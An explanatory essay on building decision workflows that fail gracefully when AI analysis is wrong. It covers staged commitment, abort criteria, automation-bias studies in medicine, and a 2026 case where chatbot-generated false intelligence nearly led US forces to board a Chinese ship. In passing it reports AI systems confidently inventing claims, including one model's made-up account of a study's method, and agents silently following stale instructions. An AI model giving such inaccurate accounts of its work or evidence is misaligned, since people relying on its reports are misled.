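# Designing decision workflows that fail gracefully when AI analysis is wrong

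## What does it mean for a decision to fail gracefully?

A decision fails gracefully when the analysis behind it is wrong but the people who relied on it can still limit the harm and recover. The phrase comes from engineering, where designers assume that parts will break and design systems so that a broken part does little damage. Organisations now have reason to think the same way about *AI analysis*, because some of it is wrong. The term here means any finding, forecast, classification or recommendation that an AI system produces and that people use to make a decision. The harm from a wrong analysis depends largely on the *decision workflow*, which is the ordered steps from receiving an analysis to acting on it, with the people and rules at each step.

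### One false report, followed into action

Suppose a manufacturer buys its pump housings from a small foundry. The manufacturer's purchasing department uses an AI system that reads news, court records and company accounts and writes a page on every supplier each quarter. On Monday the page on the foundry wrongly predicts that it will soon go bankrupt. An analyst copies the prediction into a weekly summary and leaves out the link to its source. The head of purchasing reads the summary on Tuesday, remembers a late delivery last month and finds the prediction believable. She stops new orders on Wednesday and signs a two-year contract with a competitor on Friday. Ten days later someone phones the foundry about an invoice and learns that it had no money troubles until the manufacturer, its largest customer, stopped ordering.

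Up to Thursday, the manufacturer could have undone the mistake with almost no loss, since one call would have restarted the orders. Friday's signature was the *commitment point*, the moment after which nobody can undo an action without unacceptable loss. *Reversibility* is how fully and quickly people can undo the effects, and how much they lose in doing so. It varies a good deal between the effects here. The manufacturer can pay a penalty and leave the new contract, but the foundry may not get its credit line back, in which case the false prediction will have caused the outcome it predicted.

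A better-prepared firm would face the same fortnight with three safeguards in place. Before anyone relied on the system, purchasing held a *silent trial*, running it on live cases without acting on its output so that staff could count its errors. The workflow also has a *gate*, a check it must pass before the next step may begin. Passing this gate requires *independent evidence*, which comes from neither the AI system nor the data it used, such as a call to the foundry's bank rather than a second AI system reading the same news articles. Finally, the firm practises *staged commitment*, relying on the analysis in small but increasing steps and checking each one before taking the next. It first pauses an order, then buys a trial batch from the competitor, and only then signs a contract.

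An *abort criterion* is an observable condition, written down before the analysis arrives, that stops or reverses the action when met. Here it might be "orders resume if the foundry shows audited accounts with six months of cash". The head of purchasing may override it, but only through a *waiver*, a recorded decision to proceed despite a gate or abort criterion that requires stopping. If the foundry really was failing and the firm resumed orders because the criterion was met, that was a *false stop*. A *fallback* is the method of deciding that the firm uses once it rejects the AI page, in this case the manual credit check that purchasing used before. No study has tested these measures together.

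Something close to the first version happened to United Airlines in September 2008, with a news crawler in place of the AI system. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of how it began. Late on a Saturday night, the crawler found a new link in a Florida newspaper's box of popular stories and followed it to an article on United's bankruptcy. The article was from 2002, but it had no dateline and the page showed a current date above it, so Google News indexed it as new. On Monday, a reporter for an investment newsletter who was searching for recent bankruptcies also thought the article was new and sent a summary to Bloomberg.

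Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed the rest of the morning in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. The summary went to Bloomberg at about 10:53. Four minutes later the shares began to fall from around $11.85, and by 11:00 they had touched $3.00. Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07, Bloomberg ran United's denial at 11:16, and trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25. The old article gave a share price of 97 cents, a plain clue to its age, but the one-line brief that traders saw omitted it.

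The correction was public before trading resumed, but by the economists' model the effect on the share price lasted until the seventh day. Investors who had sold near the bottom had passed their commitment point within minutes. They got nothing back because Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

### How the analysis goes wrong, and whether it shows

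Unlike Google's crawler, which found a real article, a generative system can invent a falsehood. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) describes customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, who cancelled after reading in Google search results that the firm had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, although the state had never sued it. The company counted $388,000 in terminated contracts, and one of its founders said such customers were nearly impossible to win back. In Canada, concert organisers dropped the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender, according to the lawsuit covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

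Invented facts of this kind are hard to spot from a model's confidence or tone. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models' confidence stays high and steady when they hallucinate, but is lower and less stable when their reasoning fails. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) records a single exchange in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results alongside three made-up claims about how the study worked, with no obvious change in manner. Sánchez also tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. When the evidence was buried among irrelevant files, the models put their confidence at 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers of all kinds. That share fell to about half under a provisional regrading that accepted more answers as correct.

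A model's stated confidence can still be useful. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and computed a Brier score for each model, which is the average squared gap between the probability it stated and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester, while five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. A firm can therefore get a usable signal from some systems on some questions, but it has to measure which ones.

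Stale or wrong input data is harder to see, because the system may process it correctly. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports tests in which researchers changed or corrected a web page and then asked AI search services about it again. OpenAI's service quoted the old version in about 60% of the follow-up questions, even though it had fetched the new version while handling the same question. Anthropic's service never did this. The outdated answers used fewer tokens and came back faster, but those differences were in the usage records, where a purchasing manager is unlikely to look. Printing a date on the document may not help much either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents caused models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without them, and that dates alone did little to prevent this. Systems also don't reliably mention what they relied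 on. In one case in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), coding agents followed an obsolete instruction in 78 of 80 runs, and they almost never cited the file it came from before acting on it. When there is a sign that data is stale, it tends to be in the source, as with United's 97-cent share price.

A system may also face cases unlike those it was built on. The foundry might be a family firm with few public accounts, and the system might have learned from listed companies. A system's own doubt would be most useful in such cases, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's self-assessment gets worse in them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even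 chance of settling. The model was badly overconfident, although it tended to assign higher odds to the problems it went on to solve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, and in five of them confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. With some of those models, a firm that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have sent the more accurate ones.

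The last kind of error is a correct answer to the wrong question, which is hard to detect from the output because nothing in it is false. The manufacturer asks whether the foundry will file for bankruptcy, but it needs to know whether the housings will arrive. Companies often keep delivering through a bankruptcy, as United did when it kept flying after its 2002 filing. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) distinguishes a requirement, which is what the work must satisfy, from a formalization, which is the part of the requirement that somebody has written in a form a checker can test. Even a perfectly sound checker establishes only that the work satisfies the formalization. In Tan's case study, an AI-generated design for a wing part passed all 23 automatic checks, but people still had to judge the aspects of its engineering adequacy that the checks didn't cover.

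### Rarer errors, caught errors, cheaper errors

An organisation can try to make errors rarer, catch them before acting on them, or limit the harm from those it misses. People often overlook the third option. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro contrasts "oversight", which assumes errors will occur and tries to catch them, with "guardrails", which aim to prevent them, and he favours guardrails. His doubts about late human intervention are reasonable, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. But he says little about what happens to errors that get past both guardrails and oversight, beyond remarking that managers should watch results and catch unintended consequences early.

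There will be some. Let *N* be the number of decisions a year, *e* the error rate, *c* the share of errors that people catch in time and *h* the average harm of an uncaught one. The expected yearly harm is then

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

and the three aims work on *e*, *c* and *h* respectively. Say the manufacturer screens 5,000 suppliers every quarter, or 20,000 screenings a year. A system that is right 99% of the time produces 200 wrong analyses. If reviewers catch nine in ten, 20 get through. At an invented $100,000 each, they cost $2 million. An exit clause and a trial batch that cut the average harm to $5,000 bring the bill down to $100,000. To save as much through accuracy alone, the firm would need to push the error rate from 1% down to 0.05%.

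It would also have trouble proving that it had done so. Tan calculates that showing an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, takes 299 independent cases without an error, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. By the same formula, a rate below 0.05% takes about 6,000. The result holds only for one version of the system and one population of cases, so a material change in either requires a new set of cases.

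The 1% error rate also makes the system's warnings seem more reliable than they are. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 screenings concern suppliers in trouble, and that the system errs equally often on sound and unsound firms. It then correctly flags 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 199 of the other 19,900, so two thirds of the warnings the manager receives are false. Errors can also cluster, as one stale data feed could cause most of a year's errors in a week.

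A workflow can catch an error and still fail to contain it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI that used physicians' judgements as its standard, a structured correction resolved 73.6% of the first errors, but only 39.6% of the cases ended in a safe recovery. In 21.4% of the cases, the system accepted the correction and then introduced a new, potentially unsafe problem.

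### What the idea borrows from engineering

Engineers have two older answers to the same difficulty. One is *fail-safe design*, in which a fault leads to a safe state. Early railway air brakes used compressed air to press the brakes on, so a burst hose left the train with no brakes. In George Westinghouse's later system, full pressure in the line keeps the brakes off, and when the pressure drops, each car applies its brakes using air from its own tank. A burst hose then stops the train even if nobody has noticed it.

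An aircraft in flight can't safely stop when something fails, so it needs *graceful degradation*, in which a fault reduces the service without ending it. An airliner that loses one of its engines keeps flying with less power. In a purchasing department, a fail-safe design would keep the existing supplier if the AI page were missing, while graceful degradation would let buying continue more slowly, using manual credit checks.

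The comparison fails in two places. When a brake hose bursts, the loss of pressure sets the brakes, but a false analysis arrives on time and in the usual format, so nothing triggers a fallback. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes an automatic fallback in Oralytics, a study of toothbrushing. If the algorithm could not retrieve the data it needed, the system sent a standard decision instead. This works for missing data, but wrong data would not have triggered it. Decision workflows therefore need gates and abort criteria to catch errors that do not trigger a fallback themselves.

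Doing nothing may also be unsafe, unlike stopping a train, which is usually safe. Nasdaq could halt trading, but if the foundry really is failing, the manufacturer that ignores the prediction runs out of housings and its line stops. Inaction ordinarily carries this kind of risk in medicine. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, the leading type of failure was omitting an action the system should have taken, and the potential harm increased closer to the decision to send the patient home. A rule of "when in doubt, do nothing" would add to such omissions. Tan points out that rejecting the AI's output only hands the work to the fallback, which may also be wrong or produce nothing. For decisions like these, somebody has to work out in advance which of the possible mistakes is the least bad and how long the decision can wait.

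## Why is it not enough that a person checks the AI's output?

The usual safeguard against a wrong AI analysis is to have a person read it before anyone acts on it. If this is the only safeguard, that person has to catch most of the errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Researchers can test this by giving people advice known to be wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments are in medicine and use invented patients or old images.

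### Doctors who took the wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference sources and a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. Half of the doctors were offered error-free recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

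Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

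Those averages understate the damage because they cover all six cases, and the second group had good advice in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, scores on those were about 23 points lower before adjustment. Doctors in a hospital might also do worse than those in the trial, who worked through six cases on paper. Veeva's copy of the registration mentions fatigue on long shifts among the things that could make doctors accept AI advice uncritically.

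An earlier experiment with mammograms had found an even larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the rate for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Sánchez cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

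People may keep accepting wrong AI advice even when they get feedback on every decision. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 68 people from a paid online panel of health workers, 59 of them nurses. Each person read 21 short cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. They also rated their trust before each piece of feedback, and rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. So on average they had some sense of which advice was worse, but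 they often accepted it anyway. This was a small pilot, and nobody independently verified the participants' credentials.

People can also make mistakes when the system raises no alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Researchers call such a miss an error of *omission*, as opposed to an error of *commission*, where someone follows a wrong recommendation. A purchasing manager makes an error of omission when she doesn't open a supplier's accounts because the AI page showed no warning. An organisation that reviews only the warnings will miss these errors.

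### Doctors who refused it

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI system's doses, which the researchers had made up, and the doctor set the doses again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

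Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors stopped 83% of those. The figure rises to 92% if we include the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have stopped the dose. In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

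The conditions made unsafe doses easier to catch, though. The doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told the doctors that the system had never been tested on live patients. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, but many would count as false stops.

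Küper and colleagues' 2025 study of 223 dermatologists points the same way. As Choudhury and colleagues summarise it, the dermatologists relied little on the AI and a good deal on themselves. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data with a measure that makes such studies easier to compare. It uses only the cases in which the AI is wrong. Let *B* be the share of those cases that people get right before they see the advice, and *C* the share they get right afterwards. The change is then

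Δ = *C* − *B*

and a value of zero means that the wrong advice did no net harm. Without *B*, a researcher can't tell someone whom the AI misled from someone who would have got the case wrong anyway. In one of Liu's datasets, on planning trips, people were right in only 45.7% of the cases with wrong advice, which looks bad until one sees that they had been right in 47.3% beforehand.

The dermatologists judged 24 images each, with wrong advice on five. On those five, their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. They kept a correct first judgement about 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but changed an incorrect one only about 10% of the time when the AI was right. They resisted bad advice partly by ignoring the AI's advice even when it was good. Liu found the same trade-off in an art-judgement task with 244 non-experts, where the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to score worse when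 the advice was right.

A reviewer who rejects good AI advice can leave their own errors uncorrected. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 US doctors answer four questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsider with help from GPT-4. Before the advice, only 12% chose the correct first step, sending the patient to the emergency department. After it, average accuracy across the questions rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

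Radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them, fall in between. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 radiographers and 54 students on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Where it was wrong, the radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3% and the students' from 59.0% to 49.4%. Some of this decline may be chance, because the study reports statistically significant changes only where the AI was right and for X-rays that showed an abnormality.

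### What separates the two groups

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Own answer recorded first? | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | No | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| 44 AI-trained doctors | 3 of 6 | Not required | Score 12 points lower over all six cases |
| 68 nurses and doctors | 11 of 21 | No | Accepted 50% |
| 38 intensive care doctors | 2 of 6 | Yes | Stopped 83% |
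| 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Yes | Accuracy down 7 points |
| 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 | Yes | Accuracy down 5 points |

The clearest difference, in the third column, is that wrong advice did less damage when people had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. But the studies differ in almost every other way, including how they measured the damage, so the table can't prove that the order was responsible. People may also stick to an answer they have just written down simply to look consistent, which would protect them from wrong advice without making them better at recognising it.

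It must also matter how obvious the error is. An intensive care doctor can see that an extreme dose is dangerous without knowing the best one. But refuting a plausible but wrong diagnosis takes about as much work as making the right one. The foundry page in the purchasing example had this plausible kind of error, because small foundries do go bankrupt and nothing in the prediction was absurd.

Expertise helps too, but it doesn't fully protect people from the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes the department's August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the tool was wrong, primary care doctors' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to it more than the doctors did. Yet even the doctors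 deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Because the researchers varied the order within one study, this is better evidence for the effect of order than any comparison between rows of the table.

### How a reviewer stops being a second opinion

A person's check is useful when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI. If the head of purchasing rates the foundry from its delivery record and a call to its bank, she will sometimes be wrong, but she has no particular reason to be wrong about the same supplier as the AI. Once she has read the AI's prediction that the foundry will soon go bankrupt, she is more likely to repeat its mistake. She thought of the late delivery only after reading the prediction, and it probably wouldn't have come to mind if the AI had called the foundry sound. When she approves the decision, the file shows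 two opinions that agree, but hers is based on the AI's analysis and a memory that the analysis prompted.

A person checking an AI's output may re-examine the output instead of the evidence behind it. Festor and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the 19 doctors whose eye movements they could track. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with about 960 fixations on average compared with 700 for safe recommendations, but they didn't look any more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. Something seemed wrong to them, but they went back to the recommendation rather than the evidence it should have been based on. This did little harm because they had already assessed the patient themselves, but a reviewer who starts with the AI's output has no such assessment to fall back on.

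Hiding the AI's answer doesn't make a reviewer fully independent either. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, chosen at random, the doctors saw an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, the assistant ran out of sight. When the assistant was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of the consultations where they saw its suggestions and 38.8% of those where they didn't. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09).

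The 38.8% is perhaps the more useful number for designing a workflow. The researchers had picked difficult cases, and a case that misleads a machine will often mislead a person for the same reason, such as a symptom that points to the wrong disease. A person and an AI reading the same misleading file can therefore make the same error without either influencing the other, and exposing that error takes independent evidence.

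### What dependence does to the sums

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 analyses and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 5 through, and one who catches 30% lets 35 through. An auditor who only counted signatures would see no difference, because both reviewers sign every analysis. But a firm that expects the first reviewer's performance and gets the second's will let through seven times as many errors as it planned for.

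The experiments suggest that real reviewers could fall almost anywhere in this range. If they caught errors at the intensive care doctors' rate of 83%, eight or nine of the 50 would get through, compared with 25 at the online panel's rate of 50%. Neither rate applies directly to an office, partly because between a fifth and a half of the advice in these experiments was wrong. With 50 errors in 1,000 analyses, a reviewer sees 19 sound ones for every faulty one and gets much less practice at spotting faults. Long runs of good advice could also lead people to stop checking. In a chess study that Liu reanalysed, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 positions and, in one group, only 20% of the time for the last ten. That group's share of good moves fell from about 70% to 21%, close to the AI's accuracy, and recovered only to 33% by the end, although their unaided play hadn't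 changed much.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss *m*² of them. Out of 50 errors, two reviewers who each catch 90% would then let through an average of 0.5 (0.1 × 0.1 × 50). If they miss the same errors because they read the same persuasive page, they let through 5, as many as one reviewer would alone. For two reviewers who each catch 30%, the range is 24.5 to 35. Where a pair falls within its range depends on what each reviewer sees before deciding. A pair will probably be near the upper limit if the second reviewer reads the AI's page along with the first reviewer's approval.

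Review also stops good analyses. If reviewers rejected 29% of the sound ones, as the intensive care doctors did, they would stop about 276 of the 950 along with 41 or 42 of the 50 bad ones. Nearly nine out of ten stops would then be mistaken. Each mistaken stop takes time, and after a few weeks the reviewer may well start approving analyses without properly checking them.

A more radical objection is that some reviews make results worse. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. This can happen if people override good advice more often than they catch bad advice. But an average score counts all errors alike, while a firm cares far more about the ones that lead past a commitment point. It could stop reviewing decisions it can easily reverse and use the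 time to check contracts.

### The usual remedies

Organisations often respond to automation bias by training the reviewers. All the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have reduced the harm without removing it. Liu tests training more directly, using data from an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 online participants. A tutorial helped those who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately, cutting their average error from 1.67 to 1.14. It did almost nothing to improve their answers when the AI was wrong (estimated effect −1.4 percentage points, confidence interval about −9 to +6). Apparently, people can get better at judging their own performance without getting better at recognising which advice to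 reject.

Explanations have a mixed record at best. In the Columbia study, they raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, explanations improve average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 62% of the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the average gain would be about 11 points, so anyone who judged a pilot only by averages would consider the explanations a success, even though they made the remaining errors more convincing. The doctors in Festor's study looked at the explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe. In the radiography study, accuracy across both groups on X-rays that showed an abnormality fell from 62.7% to 58.5% after people saw the heatmap, and recovered only when they saw the diagnosis itself. Sánchez adds that most explanations of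 this sort are approximations made after the prediction, so a convincing one may not describe how the system reached its answer.

A confidence label can help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. The radiographers' AI gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence, higher than the 83.6% and 97.0% it gave two correct ones. Seeing its diagnosis and confidence raised average accuracy from 49.2% to 62.6% where the AI was right, and lowered it slightly, from 58.8% to 57.5%, where it was wrong. Because people saw the diagnosis and the percentage together, the study can't separate their effects, but the percentage didn't make people reject the errors.

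Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a registered trial of a more elaborate warning. Its registration, updated in March 2026, gives a planned enrolment of 50 doctors, who use ChatGPT-5.1. According to Syfrah's copy, they evaluate six cases, and only one group gets the warning, which combines a reminder of the system's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial can show whether the combination makes doctors accept fewer wrong recommendations, but not which part was responsible, because the same doctors get both. The colours also depend on the same condition as the percentages, since a green light on a wrong answer would make matters worse.

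Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's has the best support, but in one randomised trial it did not lead to better scores than seeing the AI's analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 that analysed each case and then compared its view with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

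This need not contradict the Columbia result. Seeing the AI's answer first makes people defer to it more, and in this trial the AI scored 87% alone, so deferring usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong. A firm that wants the highest average score might reasonably show the AI's answer first. If it is more worried about the rare error that leads to a two-year contract, it should ask for the reviewer's own view first and accept that the average score may fall a little.

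The extra step also has to be hard to skip. Six of the 43 doctors whom Everett and colleagues asked to answer first broke the procedure on at least one case, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answer. All of the doctors in the other group followed theirs. Software that keeps the AI page closed until the manager has entered a rating would enforce the order better than an instruction. Answering first took about 57 seconds longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the step would add about 317 hours over the manufacturer's 20,000 screenings a year, which is a reason to require it only for warnings that could end a contract.

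She should also enter the rating somewhere the AI can't read it. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3% of those where the AI went first. The AI had apparently anchored on the doctor's diagnoses, much as doctors anchor on an AI's. If a manager types her suspicion about the foundry into the system before asking for its analysis, it may repeat that suspicion and add reasons to support it.

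## What happened when false analysis reached military commanders?

The experiments on doctors end when the participant gives an answer. In a large organisation, other people then rewrite that answer, pass it on and act on it, often without seeing the evidence behind it. People passed on false information this way twice during the American war with Iran in 2026. In one case, officials called off an armed boarding of a Chinese ship shortly before it was due to begin. In the other, American missiles hit a primary school. Most of what the public knows about the two cases comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. We can use their accounts to trace each error step by step, but not to estimate how often such errors happen.

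### A chatbot and a cargo manifest

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the episode in September, citing four people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). One of the four called the analyst's report "entirely false", although CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

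The mistake would have been easy to correct at this point, because nobody had acted on the claim and the analyst could have compared it with the intelligence it was supposed to be based on. But the analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

The report then circulated within the military. A correction now had to reach everyone who had read it, but it would still have been easy to make because no forces had moved. Any reader could have stopped the process by asking how the analyst knew what was in the hold. Instead, commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

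The military then prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's breakdown of what each source said. All four sources described plans for an interception. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Even then, the commanders could recall the aircraft and lose only fuel and time. Boarding was the commitment point, because an apology afterwards might not have stopped China from retaliating.

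Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding. The ship continued on its voyage.

### How the report's format hid its source

The commanders had some reason to trust the AI-written report. A standard intelligence report normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources and stands behind the conclusion. Nobody had properly weighed the sources for this one, but as Schuler notes, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

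Information about the source could disappear at two points. First, when the chatbot merged the public and secret material, it became harder to tell which parts of the conclusion came from an intercept, a public source or the chatbot's own guess. An intercepted message that mentioned nuclear components would be strong evidence, and a chatbot's interpretation of an ambiguous message would be much weaker, but both can end up as the same sentence about what the ship is carrying. Second, formatting the answer as a report hid the chatbot's role. An analyst reading an answer in a chat window can see that it came from a chatbot, but a reader of the finished report saw only a finding from a military command. The secrecy of the signals intelligence may have made matters worse by adding authority to the claim while limiting how many people could check it.

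People lose this kind of information too. The analyst in the purchasing example did so by copying the bankruptcy prediction into a weekly summary without its link. Some press coverage of the Chinese ship also lost information. CNN wrote that officials examined a report by a special operations analyst and found that AI had generated it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits this discovery to the analyst, who had passed on the error. The same article attributes the detail about the aircraft to "the two other sources", which suggests that four people had described the final preparations, when CNN had three. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst and leaves out the chatbot.

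These small slips in short news items affect details a careful reader would want to know, namely who knew what and how many people confirmed it. They also show why repetition is poor confirmation. Someone who checks CNN's story against five other articles is still relying on the same four people. Similarly, a commander who sees the nuclear claim in three briefings may be seeing one chatbot's answer three times.

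### What the sourcing rules require

American intelligence agencies already have rules meant to prevent this. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for their analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. Analysts must also explain how uncertain their main judgements are, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations.

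ICD 203 gives numerical meanings to words of likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, for example, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. The directive defines confidence separately, as how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst might think it likely that a ship is carrying weapons parts but have low confidence because the judgement depends on one ambiguous intercept. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite their sources.

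By these standards, the ship report should have read something like this: "A chatbot inferred from the manifest and from intercepted signals that the cargo may include nuclear components. Nobody has confirmed this, and our confidence is low." A commander would probably not have sent up aircraft after reading that, and someone would likely have asked to see the manifest.

ICD 203, which dates from 2015, has no clause requiring analysts to label a finding as AI-produced. The duty to describe methods arguably covers this, since asking a chatbot what a ship is carrying is a method of finding out, but an analyst who thinks of the chatbot as a writing tool might not see it that way. Individual agencies can add stricter rules, and practice evidently varies. Schuler relays CNN's finding that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated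 information. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, but an engineer may be able to trace an answer through a system's logs while the officer reading the report has no idea that an AI system was involved.

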